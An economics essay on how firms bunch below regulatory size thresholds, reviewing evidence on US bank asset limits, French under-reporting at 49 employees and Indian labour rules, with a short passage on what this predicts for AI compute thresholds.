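# How firms avoid regulatory thresholds, and what this predicts for AI compute limits

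## Why would a firm stop just below a regulatory threshold?

A regulatory threshold is a stated number at which stricter rules begin to apply. It may count assets, employees, users or, in some recent laws on artificial intelligence, the computation used to train a model. Firms between the same two thresholds face the same rules and form a tier. Thresholds were already in use in the US National Banking Act of 1864, which generally required a new national bank to have $100,000 in capital, but $200,000 if it was in a city of more than 50,000 people. They are very common. *Over the Line* (Labonte and Perkins, 2021), a survey of US bank rules written for Congress, reports thresholds ranging from $48 million to $700 billion in assets.

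Several sets of rules can take effect at the same threshold. When a US bank reaches $10 billion in assets, it loses its exemption from limits on trading for its own profit, faces a cap on the fees it earns from debit card payments, and gets a new supervisor for consumer law. Yet a bank with $10.1 billion in assets is hardly more dangerous than one with $9.9 billion. A large jump in obligations or cost from a very small step across a threshold is called a cliff effect. Labonte and Perkins imagine a bank whose best size, for itself and its borrowers, would be $10.1 billion, but which stays at $9.9 billion because of the rules that begin in between. The bank then forgoes some worthwhile loans. Simple arithmetic shows why this decision is sensible for the bank.

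### Notches and kinks

Economists who study taxes distinguish two kinds of break in a tax schedule: notches, where the total bill jumps, and kinks, where only the cost of going further changes. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, describes a notch as a break in the level of the choices open to a person or firm, and a kink as a break in their slope. Ordinary income tax brackets are kinks, since somebody who earns one dollar over a threshold pays the higher rate on that dollar alone. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, a review of notches in tax systems, reckons that at least half the undergraduates who start a public finance class mistake the US brackets for notches, and that about a quarter still do when they finish.

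Slemrod gives a US tax credit for retirement savings as a real example of a notch. A married couple with an income of $30,000 got back 50% of the first $2,000 they saved. At $30,001 they got back only 20%, so the extra dollar of income could cost them $600.

People react to notches much more strongly than to kinks. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, used the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Crossing into a higher bracket there raised the tax rate on a person's entire income. Self-employed taxpayers showed bunching at every notch, which means there were more of them just below the line, and fewer just above it, than a smooth distribution of people or firms would contain. A 2008 reform in effect let wage earners swap their notches for kinks. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and the new kinks produced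 none that Kleven and Waseem could distinguish from chance.

Most regulatory thresholds are notches, which is why they matter much more than a change in tax rate would. A bank that passes $10 billion in assets has to comply for its whole business, not just the part above $10 billion.

### The sizes not worth choosing

Suppose a bank earns 1% of its assets a year, and the rules that begin at $10 billion cost it $3 million a year. Just below the threshold, it earns $100 million. At $10.1 billion it earns $101 million but keeps only $98 million after compliance costs. It doesn't get back to $100 million until it reaches $10.3 billion. Between $10 billion and $10.3 billion, the bank manages more assets for less profit. Kleven and Waseem call such a range "strictly dominated" because stopping just below the threshold is better whatever the taxpayer or firm prefers.

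The width of the range is the yearly cost of the rules divided by the return on assets, so the range widens as the rules become more expensive and narrows as the bank becomes more profitable.

| Yearly cost of crossing $10 billion | Return on assets | Size at which the bank breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 1% | $10.3 billion |
| $30 million | 1% | $13 billion |
| $3 million | 0.5% | $10.6 billion |
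| $3 million | 2% | $10.15 billion |

A kink would not have this effect. Suppose the bank instead paid a charge of 0.1% only on assets above $10 billion. It would keep 0.9% on each additional dollar, so it would make $900,000 more with $10.1 billion in assets than with $10 billion. Growth would be slightly less attractive, but no size above the threshold would be less profitable than stopping at it.

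The simple version of the example probably understates the incentive to stay below the threshold. Compliance costs are seldom a flat sum. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow 2017), a theoretical paper on rules that exempt small firms, assumes a fixed cost plus a cost for each unit of output. If the invented bank paid $3 million plus 0.01% of all its assets, it would break even at about $10.4 billion instead of $10.3 billion. Growing also takes effort. Under the original flat cost, the bank earns half a million dollars more at $10.35 billion than at the threshold, but it must first find $350 million of deposits and people to lend them to, and many managers would not bother. Similarly, in Kleven and Waseem's model, some of the people who end up at the notch would otherwise have earned more than the top of the dominated range.

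In Kaplow's model, firms of middling efficiency cluster at the threshold because they would gain from growing further, but not enough to justify complying with the rules. The most efficient firms grow well past the threshold and accept regulation, while the least efficient would have stayed below it even without the rules.

In practice, many people stay above a threshold even when they lose money by it. Kleven and Waseem found this for about 90% of the Pakistani wage earners whose incomes fell in a dominated range, and for 50 to 80% of the self-employed. Some could not easily change what they earned. Others apparently did not understand the tax schedule, since people who had filed before made the mistake less often. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024), in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, include such obstacles in their model and get results closer to real data, in which people scatter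 around a kink and the range above a notch thins out without emptying. A large bank with a compliance department should probably respond more precisely than a Pakistani wage earner, though it also needs time to adjust its balance sheet.

### Six ways to stay below the line

Firms have at least six ways to keep the number a regulator measures below a threshold, and these differ in what actually changes. Stopping short of the threshold is one of them, and it is often expensive.

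1. Grow more slowly. Here the firm itself is smaller than it would have been, and somebody goes without a loan or a job. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, studied US banks after the Dodd-Frank Act, the reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis, set new rules at $10 billion. As banks came near the line they took in deposits more slowly and reported a lower return on assets. When they did cross, they sped up, mainly by buying other banks. The break-even arithmetic predicts the leap as well as the hesitation, because a bank that means to cross has every reason to land well beyond the unprofitable range.

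2. Shrink for the reporting date, also known as window dressing. The firm cuts the measured quantity for the day that counts and restores it afterwards, so that its usual size hardly changes. This works only against snapshot measurement, where the rule looks at one date and not at an average. Naylor, Corrias and Welz, in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, studied the extra capital that regulators demand of banks whose failure would harm the world financial system. They attribute to that rule about half of the year-end dip in the banks' privately negotiated derivatives.

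3. Misreport. Nothing changes but the figure on the form. French firms take on a range of duties when they reach 50 employees, and according to *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, a policy brief, a significant proportion of them deliberately declare fewer than they have. It seems to work: whether a firm meets the duties depends on the number it declares, not on the number it employs.

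4. Reorganise or relocate. The business carries on in another legal form, in another place, or with a product that differs just enough to fall under another rule. Shoppers who drive across a state border for cheaper cigarettes are doing this on a small scale. Slemrod's best example comes from Chile, which taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks. Before long buyers could get a panel truck with glass windows where the panels had been and upholstered seats in the back.

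5. Split. The total stays the same, and the firm spreads it over several legal entities that are each small enough. After Japan introduced a value-added tax in 1989, Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, found corporations clustering just below the size at which it applied in full, and traces this to large firms that incorporated their business segments separately. Households may do it too. Jerusalem's property tax charged a higher rate per square metre on the whole of any flat above 120 square metres, and Slemrod passes on the story that some people bought two smaller flats side by side and knocked down the wall.

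6. Contest the count. The firm argues that the number, properly understood, is lower: these workers are contractors, those users are duplicates. Its operations need not change at all. If it wins, the definition does. There is often plenty to argue about, since the US tax test that separates employees from contractors has twenty factors, many of them hard or impossible to measure.

Slemrod has argued since the early 1990s that taxpayers change the timing of a transaction most readily, then its accounting, and last their real behavior, such as how much they work or save. He says much of the evidence fits this order, though nobody has explained it satisfactorily. If firms treat regulation as people treat taxes, they will respond to a new threshold by changing dates and paperwork before anything else. Statistics may not show which kind of change a firm has made, because a chart of declared sizes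 doesn't distinguish a firm that has 49 employees from one that has 60 and declares 49.

### Why legislators draw bright lines anyway

Slemrod, following the economist James Mirrlees, notes that the best income tax would have no notches if legislators could give the schedule any shape they liked. The case for notches rests on factors that this theory leaves out, mainly the cost of running the system.

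A single numerical threshold is easy to apply. Banks already report their total assets, so nobody has to judge which rules apply to a bank, and a bank can see years ahead that it is approaching the line. Even the International Center for Law & Economics, which criticizes such thresholds in *How Arbitrary Thresholds Distort Financial Markets* (2026), grants that policymakers like them because they are simple and easy to administer. Labonte and Perkins add that a test with several criteria may give a bank more ways to restructure itself around the rule than a single number does. A single threshold also limits disputes to cases near the line. Slemrod compares this to grading. If marks run from 0 to 100, every student has something to gain by complaining, but with letter grades only students near a boundary do, and those students complain harder.

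A new rule that forces a bank with 20 staff to hire an accountant is a serious burden, but a bank that already has departments of accountants will barely notice it. Brock and Evans (1985) showed that where compliance is cheaper per unit for large firms, lighter rules for small ones can, under certain circumstances, leave some people better off and nobody worse off. Douglas and Land Pejoska, in *Regulation and small business*, an article for the Australian Treasury, conclude that tiered rules can raise the net benefit of regulation but also give small firms a reason not to grow.

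This argument is good but not quite as strong as it sounds. Trebbi and Zhang, whose results are reported in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition*, found that the share of labour costs US firms spend on compliance peaks at around 500 employees, where it is about 40 to 50% higher than at the smallest firms. Exemptions may partly explain why the smallest firms spend so little. Kaplow objects that exempt firms cause harm too and that an exemption shifts harmful activity towards them, so even very high compliance costs do not automatically justify a generous exemption.

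A bright line is weak mainly because its number is only a proxy for what the legislator cares about. US rules often exempt small banks for the sake of "community banks", which take deposits and lend locally. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US deposits, classified banks by what they do as well as by their assets. At the end of 2020, 284 banks above its size line of $1.74 billion still qualified as community banks, including one with almost $23 billion in assets, and 52 banks below the line did not. Legislators can add conditions to catch such cases. Labonte and Perkins suggest, for example, that a bank above $10 billion could keep its exemption if it held plenty of capital and did little trading. Such conditions make the threshold less abrupt, but they give supervisors more to check and banks more to adjust.

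AI legislators face the same choice with less information. There is no agreed way to measure, before training, how dangerous a model will be, but a developer can estimate how many floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) the training will take. Some AI rules therefore take effect at a stated number of FLOP, called a compute threshold. Many of the conditions that produce bunching elsewhere also apply to AI developers, who plan the size of a training run, count the FLOP themselves, and take on new duties when the total passes the threshold. As with the bank, whether a developer would train a smaller model to avoid those duties should depend on what they cost and what the extra computation is worth. If the duties cost little compared with the value of a better model, few developers will hold back. But a developer unwilling to use less computation might still divide a training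 run or dispute what counts toward the total, if doing so cost little enough.

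## Do banks cluster below asset-size thresholds?

US banks began clustering just below $10 billion in assets after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed new rules on banks above that size. The Act also set a stricter tier at $50 billion, but the evidence of clustering below $50 billion is weaker because so few banks are that large. Most banks near $10 billion seem to stay below the threshold for a while and then cross it, often by buying another bank. It is harder to say how much the rules cost them, though some economists have tried to estimate this from the clustering.

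### Counting the surplus

To show bunching, an economist has to know how many banks there would be just below the line if no rules began there. Nobody can observe that number, so it takes an estimate. Small banks are much more common than large ones, and the count falls smoothly as size rises. An economist can therefore fit a curve to the banks well away from the threshold and use it to predict how many there should be close by. Here are some invented figures for a rule that starts at $10 billion:

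| Assets | Banks expected from the curve | Banks observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7–8 billion | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| $8–9 billion | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| $9–10 billion | 33 | 45 | +12 |
| $10–11 billion | 27 | 15 | −12 |
| $11–12 billion | 23 | 22 | −1 |

The excess mass is the number of banks observed just below the threshold minus the number expected there, which is 12 in this example. If there are also 12 fewer banks than expected just above the threshold, the extra banks below it probably would have been just above it otherwise.

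The same figures show how far banks were willing to shrink. There should be about 27 banks with between $10 billion and $11 billion in assets. If the 12 that held back were the ones with the least to give up, they would have filled roughly the first $0.4 billion of that range. The last bank to hold back, which economists call the marginal bank, would therefore have had about $10.4 billion in assets without the rule. Shrinking and complying were equally bad for this bank, so what it lost by shrinking equals what it expected the rules to cost.

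Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, derive a formula for this last step. In their model a bank has to pay more for deposits as it grows, and it stops growing when more deposits would no longer add to its profit. Call the threshold T and the size the marginal bank would have chosen S. The cost of the rules, as a share of the bank's yearly profit, is then:

cost = 1 − (1 + ln(S/T)) × T/S

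A marginal bank of $10.4 billion implies a cost of less than 0.1% of profit. The cost is small even though the bank gave up 4% of its assets, because in this model those were its least profitable assets. A bank loses very little by being slightly below its most profitable size, but the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from that size. A marginal bank of $11 billion therefore implies a cost of 0.4% of profit, and one of $12 billion implies 1.5%.

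The formula is attractive to regulators because it uses only the sizes of banks, so they don't have to ask banks what compliance costs them. But its accuracy depends on the count of surplus banks, which can be wrong.

Managers may like round numbers. If so, banks would cluster near $10 billion even without a rule. Researchers can test this by checking for clustering at $10 billion before the rule existed and at other round numbers where no rule takes effect.

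The estimate also depends on the fitted curve. If the curve in the example predicted 36 banks between $9 billion and $10 billion instead of 33, the excess mass would shrink by a quarter. This problem is worse at the top of the range, where the number of banks falls quickly with size. In the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), Siedlarek and Wang report that almost three quarters of their observations around $250 billion were below that threshold even before new rules took effect there in 2020. Anyone who expected an even split would have mistaken this for bunching.

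Finally, there are few large banks. Researchers get a bigger sample by counting each bank once per quarter, so a bank with $9.8 billion in assets for three years appears 12 times. But these are not 12 independent decisions, so the usual statistical tests can make the results look more certain than they are.

### The line at $10 billion

The simplest evidence is a comparison of bank sizes before and after the Dodd-Frank Act. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), by Morgan and Yang of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, published in Liberty Street Economics, covers roughly five years on each side of the Act. Among all quarterly reports by banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets, the share showing less than $10 billion rose from 48% before the Act to 77% after it. Morgan and Yang found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion, or between $11 billion and $13 billion.

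They also followed banks with just under $10 billion to see which ones crossed the line and stayed above it for the next four quarters. Before the Act this happened in 25 of 167 cases, or 15%. After it, it happened in 16 of 217, or 7%. (The post first appeared with two column headings swapped, which Morgan and Yang corrected the same day. Any account in which crossings became more common has it backwards.)

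Alvero and colleagues used quarterly reports from 2001 to 2019 by banks with at least $1 billion in assets, and they ran the round-number check. They divided the number of banks slightly above each size by the number slightly below it:

| Size | Before Dodd-Frank | After Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (threshold) | 1.09 | 0.42 |
| $20 billion | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| $30 billion | 1.44 | 1.24 |
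| $40 billion | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| $50 billion (threshold) | 0.71 | 0.46 |

The drop in the ratio at $10 billion is much larger than any change at $20 billion, $30 billion or $40 billion, where no rules began. The ratio varies quite a lot at those sizes, so a modest change means little. Dhasmana (2026), in *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit*, applied a standard test for a sudden break in the number of banks at $10 billion and got a similar result. The test found no sign of a break for 2006 to 2009 (p = 0.7). For 2012 to 2019 it found a break so large that chance alone would produce one of that size only about twice in 10,000 tries.

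The estimated cost depends somewhat on the choice of curve. In their main estimate, Alvero and colleagues put the marginal bank at about $11 billion in assets and the cost of the $10 billion rules at 0.41% of profit. When they fitted a log-normal curve instead, which bends where the first curve is straight on a logarithmic scale, the cost was 0.34%.

Banks do bunch just below $10 billion, but economists disagree more about what banks do to stay there. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) began with an event study of how share prices reacted to news, which implied that banks above the thresholds would bear higher net costs. Banks just below a threshold then increased their assets and loans more slowly, and charged some borrowers more. Labonte and Perkins illustrated this kind of harm with a hypothetical bank that turns down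 worthwhile loans.

But Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that banks near $10 billion in assets mostly limited their securities holdings. They found no unusual change in the banks' small-business lending or in the interest rates the banks charged. They point out that Bouwman and colleagues' results on interest rates come from syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly and only the largest banks make in any number.

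Banks seem more likely to cut securities before loans. A bank can sell bonds in an afternoon, while turning away a borrower may lose it a customer for good. Alvero and colleagues also found that the bunching appeared almost immediately after the Act passed, and suggest that banks could adjust so fast because they held assets that were easy to sell. If this is right, borrowers lost less from the bunching than one would infer from the number of surplus banks. But the question is not settled. When Ballew and her co-authors allowed for permanent differences between individual banks, their estimates stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant.

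### The line at $50 billion

Morgan and Yang found no systematic evidence either way on whether banks stayed below $50 billion to avoid regulation, because only a handful were close enough to that threshold to study. Above it, Dodd-Frank added capital and liquidity requirements, further stress tests and a yearly plan for how the bank could be wound up. These seem like a stronger reason to stay small than anything that changed at $10 billion.

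Alvero and colleagues report bunching at $50 billion. They put the marginal bank at about $52 billion, which implies that the extra rules cost 0.11% of profit, with a standard error of 0.05. This result is not very convincing on its own, because the same estimate on data from before the Act gave 0.03%, also with a wide margin of error, and the difference between the two is not much larger than its uncertainty. In the table above, the ratio at $50 billion falls by about as much as the ratio at $20 billion, where no rules began.

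The more persuasive evidence comes from the removal of the $50 billion threshold. Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, and regulators then replaced that threshold with higher ones, including $100 billion and $250 billion. Siedlarek and Wang studied banks with between $40 billion and $60 billion in assets from 2016 to 2023. While the threshold was in force, about 75% of the observations were below $50 billion. After it was removed, that share fell, and banks crossed $50 billion about twice as often. Some of those crossings had other causes, since pandemic relief payments and inflation also increased banks' assets in the same years.

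Alvero and colleagues see the same pattern in the first year or so after the 2018 law. The cost they infer drops to almost nothing at $50 billion, where the law removed the rules, and by about half at $10 billion, where it removed only some of them. Both estimates are rough because they rest on so little data, but bunching fell more where the law removed more of the rules, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Banks probably did limit their size to stay below $50 billion, though less strongly than at $10 billion.

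### Crossing in one leap

The method treats a bank as if it chose its size only once, but banks grow, so staying below a threshold costs them more each year. The banks in Alvero and colleagues' sample grew by an average of 7.7% a year. By their formula, a bank that wants $11 billion in assets gives up about 0.4% of its profit by staying at $10 billion. A year later, at the average growth rate, it wants $11.8 billion, and staying at $10 billion costs it 1.3% of its profit.

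Inflation adds to the pressure because Congress fixed the threshold in dollars. According to Marsh and Jacobs (2026), in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, US prices have risen by about 40% since the crisis. The $10 billion threshold now applies to a bank with assets worth about $7 billion in 2010 dollars.

Few banks stay below the $10 billion threshold for good. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti counted 93 banks that reached at least $8 billion in assets before 2015. At the end of 2016, only three of them were still under $10 billion. A banking group can't avoid the threshold by dividing its assets among subsidiaries, because the rules count the assets of the whole holding company.

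Banks can choose when and how to cross the threshold. A bank with $9.5 billion in assets can reach $13 billion in a day by buying a competitor. That takes it well past the unprofitable range just above the line and spreads the cost of regulation over a much larger business. *Bright Lines*, a Wharton School policy brief by Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew, tested whether banks do this by comparing those approaching $10 billion after Dodd-Frank with similar banks before it. It found that the later group was significantly more likely to make an acquisition and paid more for it. The banks they bought were also bigger and, according to a later journal article by the same researchers, riskier.

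The higher prices may partly reflect the larger targets. Sellers may also have charged more because they knew the buyer needed a big purchase soon. Either way, the results explain why two earlier studies seem to conflict. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson found that banks slowed their growth near the threshold, but a 2020 paper they wrote with Bindal found that the rules pushed banks to grow. Ballew and her co-authors argue that the same banks do both, one after the other.

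Marsh and Jacobs studied a much longer period, from 2010 to 2024, and found that banks near a key Dodd-Frank threshold grew faster on average, mostly by merging. Growth was slower only among banks that expanded without mergers.

Mergers were common among mid-sized banks generally, so the thresholds can't explain all of these deals. At the median mid-sized bank, mergers added between 1.5 and 3 percentage points to yearly growth. The Wharton comparison with earlier banks helps isolate the threshold's effect, but only at $10 billion, because the sample has just 25 acquisitions around $50 billion, too few for the same analysis.

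Many banks paused below $10 billion and then grew considerably larger than they would have without the rule. They may also have taken on riskier partners than they otherwise would have. Regulators who see banks bunching below the threshold may therefore wrongly conclude that the rule keeps banks small.

### What the $4 million covers

The best-known number in this literature is Alvero and colleagues' estimate that Dodd-Frank cost a bank with $50 billion in assets $4.16 million a year. They compare it to the pay of 52 extra compliance officers. Readers often take it for the price of crossing the $50 billion line, but it covers the rules that begin at $10 billion as well:

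| Rules beginning at | Share of profit | Yearly cost to a $50 billion bank |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.41% | $3.28 million |
| $50 billion | 0.11% | $0.88 million |
| Both | 0.52% | $4.16 million |

The calculation assumes that the bank earns 1.6% of its assets a year, or $800 million. The bank had already been paying most of the $4 million since it passed $10 billion in assets. Siedlarek and Wang also interpret the estimate this way, and attribute about $1 million to the second threshold.

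In *Regulatory Tripwires*, the International Center for Law & Economics' critique of thresholds, Zywicki (2026) attributes the whole $4.16 million cost to crossing $50 billion, which makes that threshold look almost five times as expensive as the estimate implies. He also writes that the figure leaves out the income banks lose through the cap on debit card fees. But the method counts anything that makes a bank stay below a threshold, whether paperwork or lost income, and Alvero and colleagues cite the cap as one reason some bunching at $10 billion remained after the 2018 law.

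### Do the small costs fit the complaints?

Columbia Business School announced these results in *Avoiding a Future Bank Collapse* (2023), with the subtitle "Banks Exaggerate Their Regulatory Costs". The announcement's main example was a survey in which banks put the cost at 9.9% of profit, about 19 times what the bunching implies.

That survey covered only ten banks. The other figures that Alvero and colleagues collected are only two to four times the cost they inferred themselves. JPMorgan and Citigroup reported costs equal to 0.9% of profit. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis arrived at 1.1% by estimating the cost of new staff, and the American Action Forum arrived at 1.8% from documents in the *Federal Register*, where US agencies publish their rules. Neither asked banks what they paid. Five more surveys reported heavy burdens but gave no number.

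The high estimate is hard to reconcile with banks' actual sizes. If the $10 billion rules took 9.9% of profit, then by Alvero and colleagues' formula, every bank that would otherwise have had between $10 billion and $17 billion in assets should have shrunk to $10 billion, leaving almost no banks in that range. But Morgan and Yang found no disturbance in the distribution of banks between $11 billion and $13 billion.

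However, this argument depends heavily on the model's assumption that a bank's last billion dollars of assets earns very little. If the last billion earned as much as the first, as in the simple break-even calculation, a bank that stopped at $10 billion when it could have had $11 billion would lose 9% of its profit. The cost implied by the same marginal bank would then be more than 20 times higher, and the ten banks in the survey would appear to have answered honestly.

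Some evidence supports the model's version. Alvero and colleagues found that, before Dodd-Frank, profit margins were 2.3% among banks with around $10 billion in assets and 2.1% among those with around $11 billion. By those figures, the larger banks made almost no more profit in total. This compares different banks, and slight rounding in the margins could change the result, but it suggests that the extra $1 billion in assets was not very profitable.

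The debit card cap is harder to reconcile with the low cost inferred from bunching. The cap roughly halved the average fee, and Morgan and Yang cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that it cost banks with more than $10 billion in assets about $10 billion a year together. The averages in Alvero and colleagues' sample imply that those banks held roughly $13 trillion in assets. If the loss were proportional to assets, a $10 billion bank would lose nearly $8 million a year from the cap alone, but the bunching implies a cost of less than $700,000 for all the rules together. The biggest banks may have borne most of the loss because they issue more cards for their size. If they didn't, the inferred cost is too low.

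Alvero and colleagues compared spending on lawyers, auditors, data processing and staff at banks above and below $10 billion in assets, and found no significant increase at the larger banks after 2010. This evidence is inconclusive because those categories would not include extra capital or lost fees, and because the banks with the most to lose from crossing the threshold may have stayed below it.

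Banks may also have passed some of the cost on to customers. Dhasmana studied small-business loans that the US government partly guarantees. After Dodd-Frank, banks that crossed $10 billion in assets charged higher interest on these loans, lent smaller amounts and set shorter repayment periods. A bank that can pass on its costs has less reason to avoid the rules, so estimates based on bunching would understate the total cost to banks and customers.

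A cost of around 10% of profit seems unlikely for a typical bank near the threshold, but 1% or 2% is plausible. Even half a percent was enough to make some banks stay below the threshold, because giving up the last few hundred million dollars of assets cost them so little.

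## Are firms near a threshold really smaller, or only reported as smaller?

To tell whether firms near a threshold are really smaller, researchers compare their declared sizes with figures that managers can't easily change, such as payroll records, suppliers' invoices or electricity use. If firms bunch just below the threshold in both, they really are smaller. If they bunch only in declared size, many are probably lying.

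When there is no other figure to check the reported size against, researchers look at what else should have changed. A firm that really stopped growing should buy, invest and produce less than it otherwise would, while a firm that hid some workers will appear to produce unusually much for the number of workers it reports.

An economist who believes underreported headcounts will count existing jobs as lost, and a regulator who wrongly assumes underreporting can send auditors to firms that told the truth and stopped hiring to stay below the threshold.

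### The French spike at 49

Once a French firm has 50 employees, it must set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied the headcounts that French manufacturers entered on their tax returns and found that the number of firms drops sharply between 49 and 50 employees. In the paper's main estimate, the rules cost the same as a 2.3% tax on labour and reduce welfare by 3.4% of GDP. Much of the loss comes from unemployment, because French wages don't fall far enough to offset the cost.

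The 2.3% doesn't come mainly from the spike at 49. The number of firms falls with size along a nearly straight line if both axes are logarithmic. Above 50 employees, the French line continues at about the same slope but lower down. In the model, the proportion of firms left at each size well above the threshold is:

proportion left = (1 + t)^(−(b − 1)/(1 − r))

Here t is the cost of the rules expressed as a tax on labour, b is the steepness of the line, and r is how much output rises when a firm adds staff. With b at about 1.8 and r at 0.8, the exponent is −4, so a 2.3% tax reduces the number of firms at each size by about 9%. The value of r comes from other studies, and the tax estimate depends heavily on it. Garicano and colleagues get a tax of 5.9% if r is 0.5 and 0.7% if r is 0.9.

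Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, compared the declared headcounts with payroll records. French employers must report each employee's pay, hours and dates of employment to the social security system. In the policy brief *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, written with Flavien Moreau, they note that errors in these records can bring heavy fines. The spike at 49 disappeared when they used the records to calculate the number the tax form asks for, which is the average of the headcounts on the last day of each quarter.

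French firms are often careless when they declare how many employees they have. Only 10 to 20% of those with between 30 and 70 employees declared the number in their payroll records. But the share declaring too few rose from about 50% to 70% around the 50-employee threshold, and the errors followed a pattern that carelessness can't explain. The share of firms leaving out exactly one employee jumped at a true size of 50, the share leaving out exactly two jumped at 51, and so on, each time bringing the declared number to 49. Some firms with more than 70 people on the payroll still declared 49.

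Askenazy and colleagues tested whether noise in the payroll figures could be blurring a real spike, and found evidence against it. Firms that seem to declare one employee too few pile up at 50, but those that seem to declare one too many don't pile up at 48. Random errors would go both ways and produce both pile-ups.

### Why the false number worked

The works council and profit-sharing requirements depend on a headcount defined in labour law, which counts part-time staff in proportion to their hours, and not on the headcount firms report for tax. So it is odd that firms falsify the tax form.

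They do it because the tax headcount is usually the only figure outsiders can see. Firms file their accounts with the commercial courts, and websites show each firm's size class for free. A trade union looking for firms that ought to have a works council has little other information. Employees can't work out the legal figure because they would need to know all their colleagues' hours. The law gave full access only to an auditor appointed by the works council, so staff without a works council couldn't prove that they were entitled to one.

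Firms also risked little by lying about their headcount. The declared headcount generally has no effect on a firm's tax bill, so tax inspectors ignore it, and labour inspectors use other definitions. The share of firms with a works council jumps from about 25% to 60% where the declared headcount reaches 50, but hardly changes where the true number of full-time equivalents reaches 50. More than half of the firms that really had around 70 full-time equivalents had filed no report of a works council election.

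Challenging an employer's headcount could take years. In one case, workers went to court in 2009 over profit-sharing that they said their employer had owed them since 2005. The works council's auditor counted 50.31 workers in November 2004, while the employer's auditor counted 49.98. France's supreme civil court decided for the workers in 2017.

### How much real shrinking is left?

Garicano and colleagues considered misreporting but doubted that it could explain their results. They pointed to fines and prison sentences for lying to the authorities, and to 2,190 inspectors, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. But Askenazy and colleagues show that these threats deter firms from falsifying payroll records, not from misstating the headcount on the tax form.

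They also argue that firms just below the threshold invest more per worker and use longer hours, as firms avoiding new hires would. Yearly hours rise from about 1,650 to 1,710 per worker. This evidence is weaker than it looks if the ratios use the declared number of workers. A firm that has 51 employees and declares 49 would appear to invest 4% more per worker and have its staff work 4% longer, without any change in how it operates. The apparent bulge in productivity just below 50 could arise in the same way.

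Garicano and colleagues' best defence is that they got similar costs when they repeated their estimate with payroll data, because the estimate depends on the lower line above 50 and not just on the spike. The full-time figures they used omit almost a quarter of jobs, mostly short or badly paid ones, but their check also included a plain headcount. Still, their model predicts that some firms will really stop at 49. If the rules were keeping many firms small, the rebuilt payroll figures should show at least some bunching there, and they show none.

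Payroll records also show that firms that declared 49 employees later grew about as much as those that declared 50 or more. But in their own declarations, firms just below the threshold were two to three times as likely as others to report no change in size. Most of the French spike is therefore probably false reporting. The evidence that the threshold has no effect on growth is weaker, because the firms that under-reported had already been growing faster than the others, which makes the two groups hard to compare.

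The rules may still be expensive for owners. Askenazy and colleagues found profits of around €6,400 per employee in firms declaring 40 to 49 staff and €5,300 in firms above the threshold, a difference of about €55,000 a year for a firm of 50. The estimate by Garicano and colleagues implies a cost of about €6,700 at that size. Askenazy and colleagues are more sceptical that the rules damage the economy, yet they found the larger cost to owners. Both can be true if firms can easily lie about their size, because a firm that can avoid the rules with a false number has no need to shrink, and its size is then poor evidence of what the rules would cost it.

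Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of the difference to works councils and profit-sharing, but part of this looks like an arithmetic error. They put the council's budget, 0.2% of pay, at €29,000, but for 50 people earning about €29,000 each it would be €2,900. With that correction, the two duties explain about €30,000, or a little over half. Some of the rest may come from accounting, since a firm that expects to share its profits has a reason to report lower ones. Profit-sharing also moves money from owners to workers, so it would be wrong to count it as a loss to the economy.

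### India, where nobody had a second record

*Labor Regulations and the Cost of Corruption* (Amirapu and Gechter, 2020) uses India's 2005 Economic Census, which asked almost 42 million workplaces how many people usually worked there. Amirapu and Gechter had no payroll records to check the answers against. Workplaces with ten or more workers must register with the government, meet safety rules and pay social insurance. They also get more visits from labour inspectors, some of whom demand bribes.

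Owners had a reason to report nine workers if they thought the census takers would pass the number on. The census takers also had a reason to write down nine, because they had to fill in an extra form for every workplace with ten or more workers.

Amirapu and Gechter got around this by assuming that each additional worker is harder to hide than the last. Small business owners described sending staff out of the back door when an inspector arrived, which is possible with three people but not with 300. Suppose every firm above the threshold hides five workers. A firm with 15 then reports 10, a third too few, while a firm with 500 reports 495, only 1% too few. The figures for large firms are therefore nearly right even if they all under-report. So Amirapu and Gechter excluded workplaces with 8 to 20 workers and compared smaller workplaces with those far above the threshold.

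By this method, the rules that begin at ten workers raise the cost of each worker by 35% of the wage. Without the correction, the estimate would have been 101%. Owners also tended to round to multiples of five, which explains part of the difference. Government workplaces, where many of the rules don't apply or matter less, showed no significant effect. The much more controversial threshold at 100 workers, above which firms in most states need official permission to lay anyone off, also showed no significant effect.

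The correction would fail if firms hid a constant share of their staff, say 10% at every size, because the figures for the largest firms would then be wrong too. French records give some support for assuming they don't, since firms falsely report 49 workers less often when they have more workers to hide. The method also misses any cost that doesn't rise with the number of workers, such as a fixed registration fee, because its effect near the threshold looks the same as underreporting. Indian firms probably hide some workers, and the larger ones probably also employ fewer than they otherwise would.

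### Tax thresholds in Spain and Britain

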